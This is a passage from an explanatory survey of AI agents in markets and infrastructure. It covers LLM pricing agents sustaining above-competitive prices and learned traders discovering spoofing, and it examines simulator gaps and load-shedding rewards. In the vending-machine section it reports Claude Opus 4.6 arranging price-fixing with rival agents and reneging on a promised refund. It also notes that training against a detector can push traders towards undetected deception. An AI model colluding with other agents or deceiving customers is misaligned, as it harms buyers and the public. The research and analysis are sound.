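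The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a sentence telling the model not to undermine profitability, and the other included a sentence saying that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but the first produced higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily choose one of these sentences without realising that the choice affects what customers pay.

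To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced the models' notes. Notes about avoiding a price war raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, and notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Concern about price wars was therefore one reason prices stayed high. The exact size of the effect is less certain because the method also erased other notes.

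When the two sellers received different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. The seller reminded about undercutting earned more, so a firm whose model avoids price wars can earn less than a more aggressive rival. Telling the models to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect, although in theory it should weaken collusion.

The team repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, which gives a Δ of about 43%. This is well below the Δ the Q-learning sellers reached, but GPT-5.2 reached it in only 300 rounds, with no training in the market.

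The models also avoided competing hard in auctions. In 12 runs, two GPT-4 bidders competed for an item they valued equally, after being reminded that lower bids mean higher profits. Each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for bidders reminded that higher bids win more often. A public body that allocates contracts or licences by auction would lose that money.

### Traders and power producers that hold back

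Traders can also all profit by trading less aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied speculators with private information about an asset's value. A speculator who buys heavily pushes the price towards that value and loses the advantage. If all of them buy cautiously, the price takes longer to reach that value and each earns more, at the expense of other investors.

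Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators in an economic model with reinforcement learning programs, which sustained profits above the competitive level without communicating. They attribute this to two mechanisms. One operates when there is little random trading and many investors ignore information. An unusual market price then suggests that one program has traded too aggressively, and the others respond by trading aggressively too.

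The second mechanism, *over-pruning*, comes from biased learning. For example, cautious trading might earn 3 on average and aggressive trading 5, but the first few aggressive trades lose money. The program's estimate for aggressive trading then drops below 3, so the program stops trading aggressively and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. The program does correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps acting on them. Dou and colleagues found that over-pruning persists even where prices are highly efficient. Under either mechanism, prices can carry less information and the market can become less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price.

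In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection to the label is reasonable, especially for over-pruning, but it doesn't explain the higher profits. US law makes a similar distinction. According to *Learning to Charge More*, coordination without communication is generally lawful, and the algorithmic pricing cases in American courts have involved agreements between people. In one case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to charge those prices.

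Power producers can raise prices by withholding supply. In many electricity markets, every producer receives the price of the most expensive offer needed to meet demand. Take a town that needs 150 megawatts for an hour:

- Producer A can supply 120 megawatts at a cost of €20 each.
- Producer B offers 40 at €30.
- Producer C offers 40 at €90.

If A offers everything, the price is €30 and A earns 120 × €10 = €1,200. If A holds back 20 megawatts, the town needs some of C's power and the price rises to €90. A then earns 100 × €70 = €7,000, and the town's bill rises from €4,500 to €13,500. B also gains without doing anything. A policy rewarded for A's profit could learn to hold back power by trial and error, because the reward is the same whether a power station is withheld or broken.

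Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak that simulated a general market, not electricity specifically. Q-learning firms chose quantities instead of prices, and they produced less than in the competitive equilibrium. They produced even less when they had no memory and so could not punish one another, which suggests that they had failed to learn the best strategy. Bidding rules designed to catch deliberate schemes could miss this kind of shortage.

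### Learning to spoof

Some profitable tactics are plainly manipulative, whereas holding back can look like ordinary caution. In *spoofing*, a trader places orders it means to cancel. A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares at around €10.00 might post very large buy orders at €9.98. Other traders see the apparent demand and raise their bids to €10.03. The trader sells at that price, cancels the buy orders and is €30 better off. The tactic depends on others learning from the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell.

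In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd tested whether a program would discover spoofing. He first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a second program to recognise the spoofer's pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learning trader rewarded only for profit, which learned to spoof on its own. When he used the recogniser to adjust the trader's rewards and choices, the trader stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though less than it could have made by spoofing.

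This is encouraging because the unwanted behaviour was hard to define in code but could be recognised from examples. The protection still depends on how well the recogniser works. If deceiving others still earns a trader more, training can push it towards forms of deception that the recogniser misses, much as new attacks on Go programs got past defences trained on old ones. US law also defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order, which is hard to establish for a policy that nobody told to spoof.

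### Language models rewarded for winning customers

Companies can also train language models to compete for attention. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

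Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
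| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The often-quoted 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Most of the other changes are much smaller, but nine of the ten are increases. A seller that sends millions of messages would notice even a small increase. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell while the model became more popular, so competition does not always reward dishonesty.

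Winning and lying are less closely linked than the title suggests. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the untrained model's, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the harm may therefore come from retraining the model rather than from what customers prefer. El and Zou also tested the Llama sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the persuasive effect carries over from simulated customers to people, but not that the people were responding to false claims.

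### Vending machines, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, studies longer chains of decisions. In its Vending-Bench simulation, introduced in 2025, a language model orders stock, sets prices and manages cash for a vending machine. Early models often failed through confusion, for example by losing track of deliveries.

By 2026 the main concern had changed. Fish and colleagues had let their sellers communicate only through prices, but they note that models in an Andon Labs experiment used other available channels to collude. Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6, competing against machines run by other models, persuaded its rivals to fix prices. It also promised a customer a refund and then did not pay it. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the test is better evidence of how the model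 behaves under strong encouragement than under ordinary instructions.

The real shops had almost the opposite problem at first. In spring 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and the shop lost money. Later versions of the shop, with newer models and improved tools, did better.

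The simulated business and the office shop differed in model, instructions and customers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of moving to a real shop, but it shows that a simulator can miss important pressures. The office staff bargained, joked, tested the shopkeeper's limits and could complain in person. A model trained only to resist such customers might become profitable by treating them worse.

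### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations around 2017. Stéphanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Stations do not announce when they adopt it, so the economists inferred adoption from sudden shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals.

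According to Frick's summary of the results, a station's average margin rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had also adopted the software, but did not change significantly when only one station had. The rise took a couple of years, about as long as people have taken to learn to coordinate petrol prices elsewhere.

As in the simulations, prices rose gradually and only where several sellers used software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso likewise found that their trained sellers lost most of their pricing power against rivals that followed fixed rules, with the price index falling from 0.67 to 0.16. If the software had simply been better at estimating demand, a station should have gained from it even when its rivals did not adopt it.

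Q-learning would need far more than two years to learn if prices changed hourly, so its speed does not match the field data. The software also differs. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) identifies the German product as Pricecast Fuel, which uses deep neural networks. We still can't tell from this which outcomes its developers rewarded, whether it kept learning while in use, or what limits station owners set.

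Several different programs could produce the same margins. One might have learned to punish price cuts. Another might match any cut within minutes by a fixed rule, which leaves a rival little to gain from cutting. A third might have stopped trying low prices after a few bad results, as in over-pruning. Station managers could also have raised their target margins once they saw that the competitor's software followed their prices.

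These explanations differ in what each program would do after a price change that never happened, so they are hard to separate using records of what the stations did. In simulations, researchers can force any price change, but only on programs they built themselves. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and competition authorities could obtain a firm's actual software and test it in a copy of its market. To tell punishment from habit, investigators would need to force price rises as well as cuts, and to pair the software with a rival it had not trained against.

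## Measured gaps between simulators and real equipment

Training a policy in a simulator, like testing pricing software in a copy of its market, works only if the copy behaves like the original. In most of the studies below, researchers moved a whole trained policy from a simulator of a system to the system itself, rather than from an unrelated game. Even then, the policy can lose most of its performance.

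### Five causes of the gap

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, distinguishes two sources of the sim-to-real gap. The simulator may be wrong from the start, or the equipment may drift away from it as temperatures change and parts settle. For power grids and logistics, five more specific causes matter.

The first gap is wrong physics. Suppose electricity costs €50 per megawatt-hour at night and €55 in the evening. In a simulator that ignores battery losses, buying 10 megawatt-hours at night for €500 and selling them in the evening for €550 earns €50. A real battery that returns 80% of its charge delivers only 8 megawatt-hours, which sell for €440, so the same trade loses €60. A policy trained in this simulator would make that trade every day.

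Delays and sensor errors can do as much harm. Most simulators carry out actions instantly, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), while real machinery takes time. A grid policy that ignores how long circuit breakers take to operate could switch several in quick succession and cause a short circuit. A sensor that overstates a battery's charge could lead a policy to rely on evening power that the battery can't supply.

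Simulators also leave out rules. A simulated delivery fleet can use any street at any hour, although the real city bans lorries from some streets in the morning. Grid simulators omit several constraints that operators apply to switching.

Rare events may be missing from the data. If an ice storm that brings down several power lines comes once in 20 years on average, there is about an 86% chance that three years of records contain none. If they contain none, a policy trained in a simulator built from those records gets no practice at handling such a storm.

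Finally, people respond to the policy. Suppose a policy offers cheap electricity at 2am because demand was low then last year. If 5,000 drivers charge their cars at that hour, drawing 7 kilowatts each, they add 35 megawatts of demand. Last year's records don't show this peak because nobody had offered the price before.

### The simulation lemma

A small error at each step can add up to a large error in a policy's expected reward. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, puts a limit on the total. Let V be a policy's average total reward, with γ again discounting later rewards. Let e be the largest *total variation* error in any situation, meaning the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version that also covers errors in the reward. If the simulator has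 the reward right, and rewards lie between 0 and R_max, it reduces to

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γ e R_max / (1 − γ)²

If a simulator puts a share e of the probability on the wrong next states, later rewards can change by at most e × R_max/(1 − γ), because R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return. The error can recur at every step, and with discounting all the steps count as 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound is the product of these two quantities and γ, or γ × e × R_max/(1 − γ)². The factor γ appears because a wrong next state affects rewards only from the next step on.

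With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9 × R_max. The largest possible return is 100 × R_max, so an error of 0.001 per step can shift the policy's value by up to about 10% of the maximum.

Lobel and Parr (2024) showed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the original formula overstates larger errors. That formula adds e at every step, so the total misplaced probability eventually exceeds 100%. Their bound instead uses the overlap between the real and simulated futures, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. The table gives both bounds for γ = 0.99, as a share of the largest possible return.

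| Error per step | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 49.7% |
| 0.05 | 495% | 83.2% |

No tighter bound is possible, because some systems reach this one exactly. For example, a grid might earn a reward of 1 in every five-minute step until it fails permanently. If the simulator omits a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that failure at each step, the policy is worth 100 in the simulator and 91 on the real grid.

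These bounds compare one policy in two settings, but engineers usually want to know how far the best policy in the simulator falls short of the best policy for the real system. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is at most twice the single-policy bound, or about 18% for an error of 0.001.

In practice nobody can measure e for a real grid, because e is the largest error over every possible situation and action. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) instead averages the error over the situations the policy reaches in the simulator, but this doubles the constant. Errors in other situations then don't matter, but training changes which situations the policy reaches.

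### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

Suppose engineers use a simulator to compare 1,000 dispatch plans that would each earn exactly 100 on the real grid. The simulator's estimates are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically be about 116, but that plan will still earn 100, because choosing the highest estimate favours plans that the simulator overestimates.

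A reinforcement learning agent makes this kind of choice repeatedly, and it can also steer towards situations where a favourable error recurs. In the battery example, the simulator is wrong only when the battery is in use. If the battery sat idle in most of the test data, the simulator would look very accurate, yet the trained policy would use the battery every day.

In *Learning to Staff* (2026), a study of warehouse staffing, a hand-built simulator predicted total throughput with an average error of 9.5%, but its error was 62.7% for one of the buffers where goods wait between stages. A simulator learned from data had a larger error for total throughput (15.8%) but a much smaller one for that buffer (25.6%). A policy trained in the hand-built simulator could move workers in a way that fills the buffer, and the predicted throughput might not show the problem.

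Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose building simulators through a zero-sum game. One player adjusts the simulator, and the other looks for policies whose simulated and real values differ most:

min_M̂ max_π |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

Here M is the real system and M̂ is the simulator. The researchers tested a practical version of their method on five control tasks, using data that under-represented difficult moments such as contact with the ground. In the pendulum task, the method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the difficult regions from 0.178 to 0.081. Comparing only the averages would therefore favor the simulator that was less accurate in the difficult regions.

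They then trained policies entirely inside learned simulators for four tasks. Policies trained in ordinary simulators failed on three tasks, while those trained in the new kind came close to the best possible result on all four. The "real" system in these tests was a physics program, so the second player could safely seek out situations that the learned simulator predicted badly. A grid company could not push a live network into such situations to collect data.

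### Battery losses and biased sensors

Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025), in *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, studied a small grid with a solar module, a battery and one electrical load. Ideal simulators often neglect battery losses, and some charge sensors add noise and a constant bias. The researchers corrected for both without first measuring the physical system:

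- A classifier learned to recognise situations that would be unlikely on the target system. During training, it lowered the reward for actions that led to them.
- A second network, trained on records of scheduled operation, removed errors from the sensor readings before the policy used them.

In runs with 10 random seeds at each of three battery efficiencies, the method cut energy costs by up to 2.6% at 80% efficiency, 17.5% at 65% and 10.2% at 50%, and kept voltages within safe limits. The benefit was small for the most efficient battery. The target grid may have been simulated, since exact battery efficiencies are much easier to set in software than on hardware.

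### A game policy behind a camera

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) moved a whole game-playing policy onto physical equipment, though it kept playing the same game, Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Their platform costs less than $400, not counting the computers.

In ordinary simulation, the program receives a perfect image and the game waits for each move. The researchers first replaced the image with a camera pointed at a screen. In the full set-up, the game also ran without waiting for moves, and the program played through an emulated keyboard that held each key for 116 milliseconds. They trained one policy in each setting for 10 million steps. In the table, 0 is random play and 1 is the average human score.

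| Policy trained in | Score in simulation | Score with camera only | Score in full set-up | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.6 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.3 days |
| Camera only | – | 0.65 | – | 8.2 days |
| Full set-up | – | – | 0.49 | 19.1 days |

The camera alone made the simulation-trained policy fail, though its images were only slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which would hardly trouble a human player. Training on the real equipment helped, but the resulting policy was just as fragile. When the researchers shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, both policies trained with a camera fell to about 0.02.

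The policy was trained in simulation only on perfect images, and the researchers did not try to prepare it for a camera. The collapse therefore shows what can happen without precautions, but it is little evidence of how a carefully prepared system would perform. With one training run per setting, it is also unclear how much of the difference between 0.65 and 0.49 is due to chance.

### Heating a research factory

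The factory heating experiments are closer to everyday resource allocation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that ran the high-temperature heating network of the ETA Research Factory, a test site for industrial energy systems. Every three minutes, the policy decided how to run a boiler, a heat store and two gas units that produce both heat and electricity. If the temperature in a separate buffer tank left its permitted range, the factory's rule-based controller took over until the temperature recovered.

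The engineers trained the policy in a detailed simulator fitted to measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were within 6% of the measured totals for electricity and within 5% for gas. The engineers then compared the policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Policy, simulated | Rules, real | Policy, real |
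|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the policy cost 18% less than the rules and kept the heat closer to its target. On the real plant, it cost slightly more than the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times theirs. Three days are too few to conclude much from the small difference in cost, especially since the two real runs started from different conditions, but the larger shortfall is harder to dismiss.

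Several of the simulator's settings had already ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges during fitting, which suggests that they were compensating for a fault in the model or the measurements. Matching two-day totals to within 5 or 6% is also weak evidence that the simulator can predict the temperature in one tank at a given moment.

Not all of the policy's faults came from the simulator. In both settings, the policy kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, left one gas unit idle and failed to take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute these faults mainly to missing forecasts, the weights in the reward and too little emphasis on future rewards, so they would have occurred even with a perfect simulator.

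### Speed limits on Interstate 24

A policy trained in simulation has worked much better on a motorway in Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, trained a policy shared by eight simulated speed-limit signs on a seven-mile stretch of road. In March 2024 they used it to control 67 real signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, the policy sets each sign to one of five speed limits, based on nearby traffic and the limit at the next sign ahead.

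*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) compared sensor readings from ten simulated runs and ten days of real traffic. The simulated runs closely resembled one another, while the real days varied. The simulated readings differed more from the real ones than readings within either group differed from each other.

Most of the corrections were due to rules missing from training. In training, every sign could show limits up to 70 miles per hour, but six of the real westbound signs have lower maximums. Over six months and 34 million decisions, fixed safety rules lowered the policy's chosen limit for this reason in 16.1% of westbound cases. On westbound signs with the normal maximum, 98.4% of the policy's choices needed no correction. In the eastbound rush hour, 86.5% needed none, so the policy was corrected more often when the road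 was busiest.

A choice that is allowed to stand has broken no rule, but it may still be a poor choice. A comparison with the rule-based program that previously ran the signs gives better evidence. The new system correctly warned drivers of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, an improvement of 14% over that program. The crash rate fell by 26% from one year to the next, but that preliminary comparison cannot separate the effect of the signs from the effect of other changes on the road.

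Simulator errors may have mattered little for this task, because a sensible speed limit depends mainly on the traffic just ahead. The policy could therefore do well without an accurate prediction of how drivers would respond. The engineers had assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, and they tested the policy at other rates before using it. They also monitored it on live data for about a month and blocked choices that broke known rules.

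### Warehouses

Warehouse researchers often rely on simulators or past records. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) tested its policy in a simulator that leaves out low-level physical detail. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) estimated that a policy for regulating the flow of goods would raise long-term reward by 23%. That estimate relied on models fitted to data, which, like simulators, can contain errors that make a policy look better than it is.

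Details left out of a simulator can change the result. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a warehouse simulator with changing orders, random breakdowns and robots that move differently from one another, and leading algorithms often faltered in it. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) also used real robots, and treated differences in sensing and control delays as part of the gap between simulation and reality that its policy had to handle.

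### Three remedies and their limits

*Domain randomisation* means training a policy in many versions of the simulator, with settings ξ drawn from a range p:

max_π E_{ξ∼p}[J(π, ξ)]

Unlike adversarial training, which prepares for the worst case, this method aims for the best average performance over the range. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* reports that policies trained this way have moved to real particle accelerators with little or no further training.

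A policy trained to do well on average across randomised settings may not suit any particular machine. Suppose engineers vary battery efficiency evenly between 60% and 100%, and the policy's inputs don't identify the battery. It will trade whenever the evening price is more than 1.25 times the night price, the break-even point for an 80% efficient battery. With a 95% battery it passes up profitable trades at a ratio of 1.2, and with a 65% battery it loses money at 1.3. A policy with a memory could estimate the efficiency from its first few trades. Even then, randomisation covers only the settings that engineers thought to vary, so varying battery efficiency would not prepare the policy for a lorry ban.

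Engineers can instead fit the simulator to measurements. This would directly correct the error in the battery example, but it takes effort and has to be repeated as equipment ages or changes. The factory heating policy fell short even though its simulator had been carefully fitted. Engineers can also learn little about how a grid behaves near collapse from measurements taken on ordinary days.

The third remedy is *fine-tuning*, which continues the training on real data. It can correct errors nobody has identified, but the data arrive slowly. At one decision every five minutes, the 10 million steps of the Breakout experiment would take 95 years on a power grid. Fine-tuning needs far fewer steps because the policy already works to some extent, but it cannot teach a policy to handle a blackout unless the data contain one.

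In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared 18 remedies for simulator mismatch in traffic-light control on ten road networks. They trained policies in one simulator and used a second in place of real streets, so they could introduce one kind of mismatch at a time. A delay of 20 to 60 seconds before a light changed reduced performance most, but it was also the easiest mismatch to correct. The successful methods predicted traffic conditions at the moment the change took effect. Training with the delay but without that prediction helped much less.

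Estimating what had changed generally worked better than training a policy to ignore the change, but domain randomisation did about as well when vehicles behaved differently. When the real lights did not allow certain signal changes, randomisation combined with a filter on illegal actions did best. No remedy helped on every network when sensors were faulty, vehicles behaved differently or the objective changed. With failed sensors, even the best remedy often left traffic worse off than no remedy at all, so engineers need to test the remedy as well as the policy.

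People's reactions are the hardest cause of the gap to remove. A simulator fitted to last year's driver data models how drivers behaved under last year's prices. Fine-tuning can capture their response to the new policy, but every update changes the prices, and drivers may adjust again.

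## Tactics that win by giving something up

A *sacrificial tactic* gives up some units, customers or assets to improve the total score. Chess players admired AlphaZero for giving up pawns and pieces to get a more active position. This harms nobody in a board game, because every piece returns for the next game. In a power grid, the same kind of tactic may leave one district without heating on a winter night.

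### Eurisko's fleets

The best-known example predates modern reinforcement learning. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on warships. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the program altered a fleet, simulated a battle, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules for the next attempt. Lenat checked the results about every 12 hours of machine time and removed rules that looked wrong. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

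Eurisko's search began with a fleet of 20 large ships, much like those most other entrants brought. By the 1981 tournament, it had settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank 5. After four exchanges, it had lost 50 ships and the enemy 19, which left 46 against 1. The losses did not carry over, because the organisers restored the winner's whole fleet before the next round.

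Part of the advantage came from gaps in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat thought few of the program's findings would apply to real naval design.

The organisers then changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

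The most repeated part of the story appeared much later, in *How David Beats Goliath* (Gladwell, 2009), which quotes Lenat as saying of the 1982 fleet that "if any of our ships got damaged it would sink itself". Damaged ships made the fleet less agile, and sinking them restored its agility. Lenat called such solutions "socially horrifying".

The accounts from the 1980s describe both victories but do not mention ships sinking themselves. Lenat recalled in 2009 that the 1981 fleet had "absolutely no defense and no mobility", but Lenat's 1983 paper and Johnson's article both describe heavy armour. Lenat may have confused the two fleets after almost three decades, since the 1982 ships had no armour. The design of the 1982 fleet might settle the question, but the wargaming blog *Hobby Pages* (2025) reports an unsuccessful search for it.

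*Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft from the time, makes the self-sinking story more plausible. It proposed letting players abandon damaged ships, and a comment in it adds that a fleet's agility should depend only on the ships still taking part. Under those rules, abandoning a crippled ship would have the effect Lenat described. The draft also penalised the tactic by counting abandoned ships at their full original value when comparing losses. It does not show which rules the organisers finally adopted.

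A score that averages only the survivors can rise when the weakest one is lost. Suppose a fleet's agility is the average over its surviving ships, and four ships score 6, 6, 6 and 2, the last because it is damaged. The average is 5, and it rises to 6 if the damaged ship sinks. Similarly, a grid company judged by the average voltage of its *connected* customers could improve its score by disconnecting those with the worst voltage.

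### Why a summed reward permits sacrifice

Counting everyone does not rule out sacrifice if the reward adds the results together. Suppose the reward is

R = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ − kS

where uᵢ is the energy that district i receives, wᵢ is its weight, S is the number of times the operator switches a district off or on, and k is the cost of each switching. Cutting off district 1 raises R whenever the other districts gain more, after weighting, than district 1 loses. The formula contains no opponent, so a policy that has never played a game can learn the same tactic.

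Take three districts that each need 10 megawatts (MW), and a shortage of 10 MW that lasts six hours. The operator must keep one district disconnected at any time, and has two obvious plans:

- Cut one district for all six hours. It loses 10 × 6 = 60 megawatt-hours (MWh), and the operator switches twice, once off and once on.
- Cut each district for two hours in turn. Each loses 20 MWh, which again makes 60 in total, but the operator switches six times.

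With equal weights, the energy terms are the same for both plans, so the switching term decides between them. The first plan totals 60 + 2k and the second 60 + 6k, so any k above zero makes the optimiser cut one district throughout. Switching does wear out equipment, and a district that has been cold for two hours draws extra power when all its heaters start at once.

The reward does not determine which district loses power, since all three are identical. In practice, the choice will depend on some small difference, such as a slightly higher forecast for one district. A trained policy that always picks its highest-valued action will make the same choice whenever the same conditions recur. After ten such evenings, one district has lost power for 60 hours and the others for none, whereas rotation would have cut each off for 20.

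A summed penalty can favour rotation if it gives more weight to long outages. Suppose each district's penalty is the square of its hours without power, and each switching adds k. Cutting one district for six hours then gives a total of 36 + 2k, cutting two for three hours each gives 18 + 4k, and rotating among all three for two hours each gives 12 + 6k. Rotation has the lowest total when k is below 3, sharing the cuts between two districts does from 3 to 9, and cutting a single district does above 9. Squaring the hours may better reflect the actual harm, since food spoils and homes cool as an outage goes on. But somebody still has to decide how to weigh switchings against hours without power.

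### How learned load shedding sets an exchange rate

Learned load shedding was developed outside the grid contests, which rewarded survival. An early example, *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Huang et al., 2019), took only its algorithm from games. It used the deep Q-network, a form of Q-learning that DeepMind had made famous with Atari video games.

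The controller deals with an emergency that lasts seconds. After a short circuit, the motors in air conditioners can stall and hold the voltage down across a wide area. Every tenth of a second, the controller can cut 20% of the original load at any of three points on a simulated 39-bus grid. Its reward at each step is

r = −260V − 150P − 3I

where V is the total amount by which voltages fall short of a recovery standard, P is the load cut, and I counts attempts to cut load where none is left. V and P are in the grid's reference units. If any voltage is still below 95% of normal more than four seconds after the fault has cleared, the reward is −1,000 instead.

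These weights determine how the controller trades customers' power against stability. Cutting 0.1 units of load loses 15 points, as much as a voltage shortfall of about 0.058 at one location for one step. Cutting up to 6.7 units is worthwhile if it avoids a single −1,000 penalty. Huang and colleagues estimated a rough range for the weights by trying random actions in the simulator. They then trained controllers with several combinations from that range and kept the combination that performed best. This procedure does not measure the harm an outage does to a household or a clinic.

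Of 960 test scenarios, 462 needed load shedding, and in 92% of those the controller earned a higher reward than conventional relays, which cut load automatically when the local voltage drops. It also beat a method that plans ahead with a model of the grid, in 57% of scenarios when the model was accurate and in 91% when two of the model's air-conditioner settings were off by 10%. All these comparisons use the reward, so they don't test whether its exchange rate is right.

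The controller could cut load at only three points, so the designers had settled in advance who could lose power. The reward penalises each unit of load cut equally at all three points, so it favours cutting wherever that restores voltage best, regardless of who lives there. The controller's inputs also cover only the last second, so it cannot take into account whether a neighbourhood lost power the week before.

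Conventional relays have no such memory either. Huang and colleagues point out that relays at different substations do not coordinate and may cut more load than necessary. If a learned controller cuts much less in total, even the customers it cuts most often could be better off than before. Checking this would require a record of cuts by location over many emergencies, not just a total reward.

Later researchers changed the method more than the basic trade of shedding load to protect the grid. Zhang, Yue and Wang (2021), in *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined learning with an expert system and built the voltage standard into both the reward and the controller's inputs. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, noted that learned control usually cannot guarantee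 a grid's safety and designed a version meant to make voltage recovery safer. Both teams tested their methods in simulation.

Grid controllers from 2026 still add unlike goals together, including those that do not shed load. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) weights a unit of line overload or voltage violation 100 times as heavily as a unit of operating cost. The reward in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) combines overloaded lines, overloads that would follow a single failure, and the damping of oscillations. The researchers created a comparison agent that ignores oscillations just by setting one weight to zero.

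Engineers can give hospitals or vulnerable customers a higher weight, but fixed weights go out of date. *Distributed Priority-Based Load Shedding over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2024) lists new forecasts, shifts in the energy market and changes to the priority list as reasons to retune them, which is hard to do during an emergency.

In a simulation in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025), two plans cut the same total amount of energy but divided the cuts differently among customers, so an operator who monitored only the total could not have told them apart. The baseline controller minimised a weighted cost over one day of shortages, and the researchers chose weights that put customers with medical or accessibility needs at a disadvantage. These customers bore 49.72 of the 76.51 MWh cut, or 65%. When a cap on the disparity between groups triggered a fallback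 plan, their share fell to 14.22 MWh, or 19%. The data were synthetic and the baseline was unfair by design, so the result is weak evidence of how often real controllers behave this way.

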